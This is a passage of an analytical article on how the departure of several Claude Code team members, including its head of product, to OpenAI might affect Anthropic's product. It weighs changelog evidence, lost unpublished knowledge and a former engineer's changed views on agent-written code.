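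The November updates also let scheduled tasks run for up to 30 days, made the code-review command examine all the changes on a branch, and gave administrators new ways to control sign-in. September's version 2.1.277 had also combined one notable feature with dozens of repairs. The feature let Claude Code read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that other coding agents also use, in projects without a CLAUDE.md. One of the repairs was for searches that failed to start but returned "no matches" to Claude.

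Even a complete count for both periods would be weak evidence of Wu's effect. Some of November's features must have been under way before she left, since she had said that large infrastructure projects took months. Two other prominent colleagues left at almost the same time, so nobody could separate the effect of her exit from theirs. A changelog also can't show whether the team is choosing the right features, because it counts useful features and ones that a good product manager would have stopped alike.

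### What Anthropic lost and OpenAI gained

The departures of Wu, Shihipar, Morris and Lau could have hurt the team more together than separately. If only one had left, the other three could still have explained why the team had rejected an earlier design. With all four gone, the team may have lost some of that knowledge. Its written principles would help with future decisions, but they listed users and priorities and did not record every failed prototype.

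Anthropic's desktop app may have been the most vulnerable part of the product, because its creator had left just as the team was spending less time in the terminal and more in the app. Work on the app continued after he left. For example, the 1 December release let people open it from the terminal on Windows computers with Arm processors. But a compatibility update is much easier than another redesign like the one Morris led in April.

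How much OpenAI gained from Wu and Shihipar depends partly on what it already knew. They had described many of their methods in public, and the accidental release of Claude Code's source code had exposed more. OpenAI had also found on its own that shorter prompts worked better, months before either arrived.

The unpublished knowledge is probably more valuable. Wu had not disclosed the exact standard for releasing a prototype or which promising ideas had failed to meet it. She may have a duty to keep this confidential, but she can hardly forget which kinds of idea failed, and remembering one or two could save OpenAI weeks of work on a feature that users would abandon.

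Shihipar's views had also changed since he worked on Claude Code. In an interview recorded at an AI Engineer conference and released around the time he joined OpenAI, he said he no longer believed an agent should do everything through the command line. His doubts came partly from making a game with AI in his spare time. The model had made many design decisions he didn't know about, and he discovered some of his characters' behaviour only when he played the game.

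In response, he created a folder called `/human`, where all code must have full comments, descriptive names and short lines so that he can read it like a specification. AI writes the underlying engine, and he changes the design himself. If OpenAI wants him for his ideas about the next generation of coding tools, this approach may matter more than anything he remembers about Claude Code's internals. Anthropic's engineers can also learn about it from the interview.

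There are also good reasons to think Claude Code doesn't need any of these people. Better models probably explain much of its growth, as they do for Codex, and Wu had given the model most of the credit in 2025.

By Amplifying's count, Claude Code's use on public projects was also still very high in late November. That is reassuring about the product as it stood, but the departure of its head of product was unlikely to make developers stop using it within a month. They had already set it up, and the model behind it didn't depend on her.

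The departures probably did little harm to Claude Code in 2026. They posed a greater risk to features the team had not yet chosen, especially in the desktop app and where Anthropic's products overlap. A new product lead could manage that risk well, and might be more willing than Wu to remove features she had helped release. But Anthropic would be competing with a company that now employed two people who knew how the Claude Code team had made such decisions.
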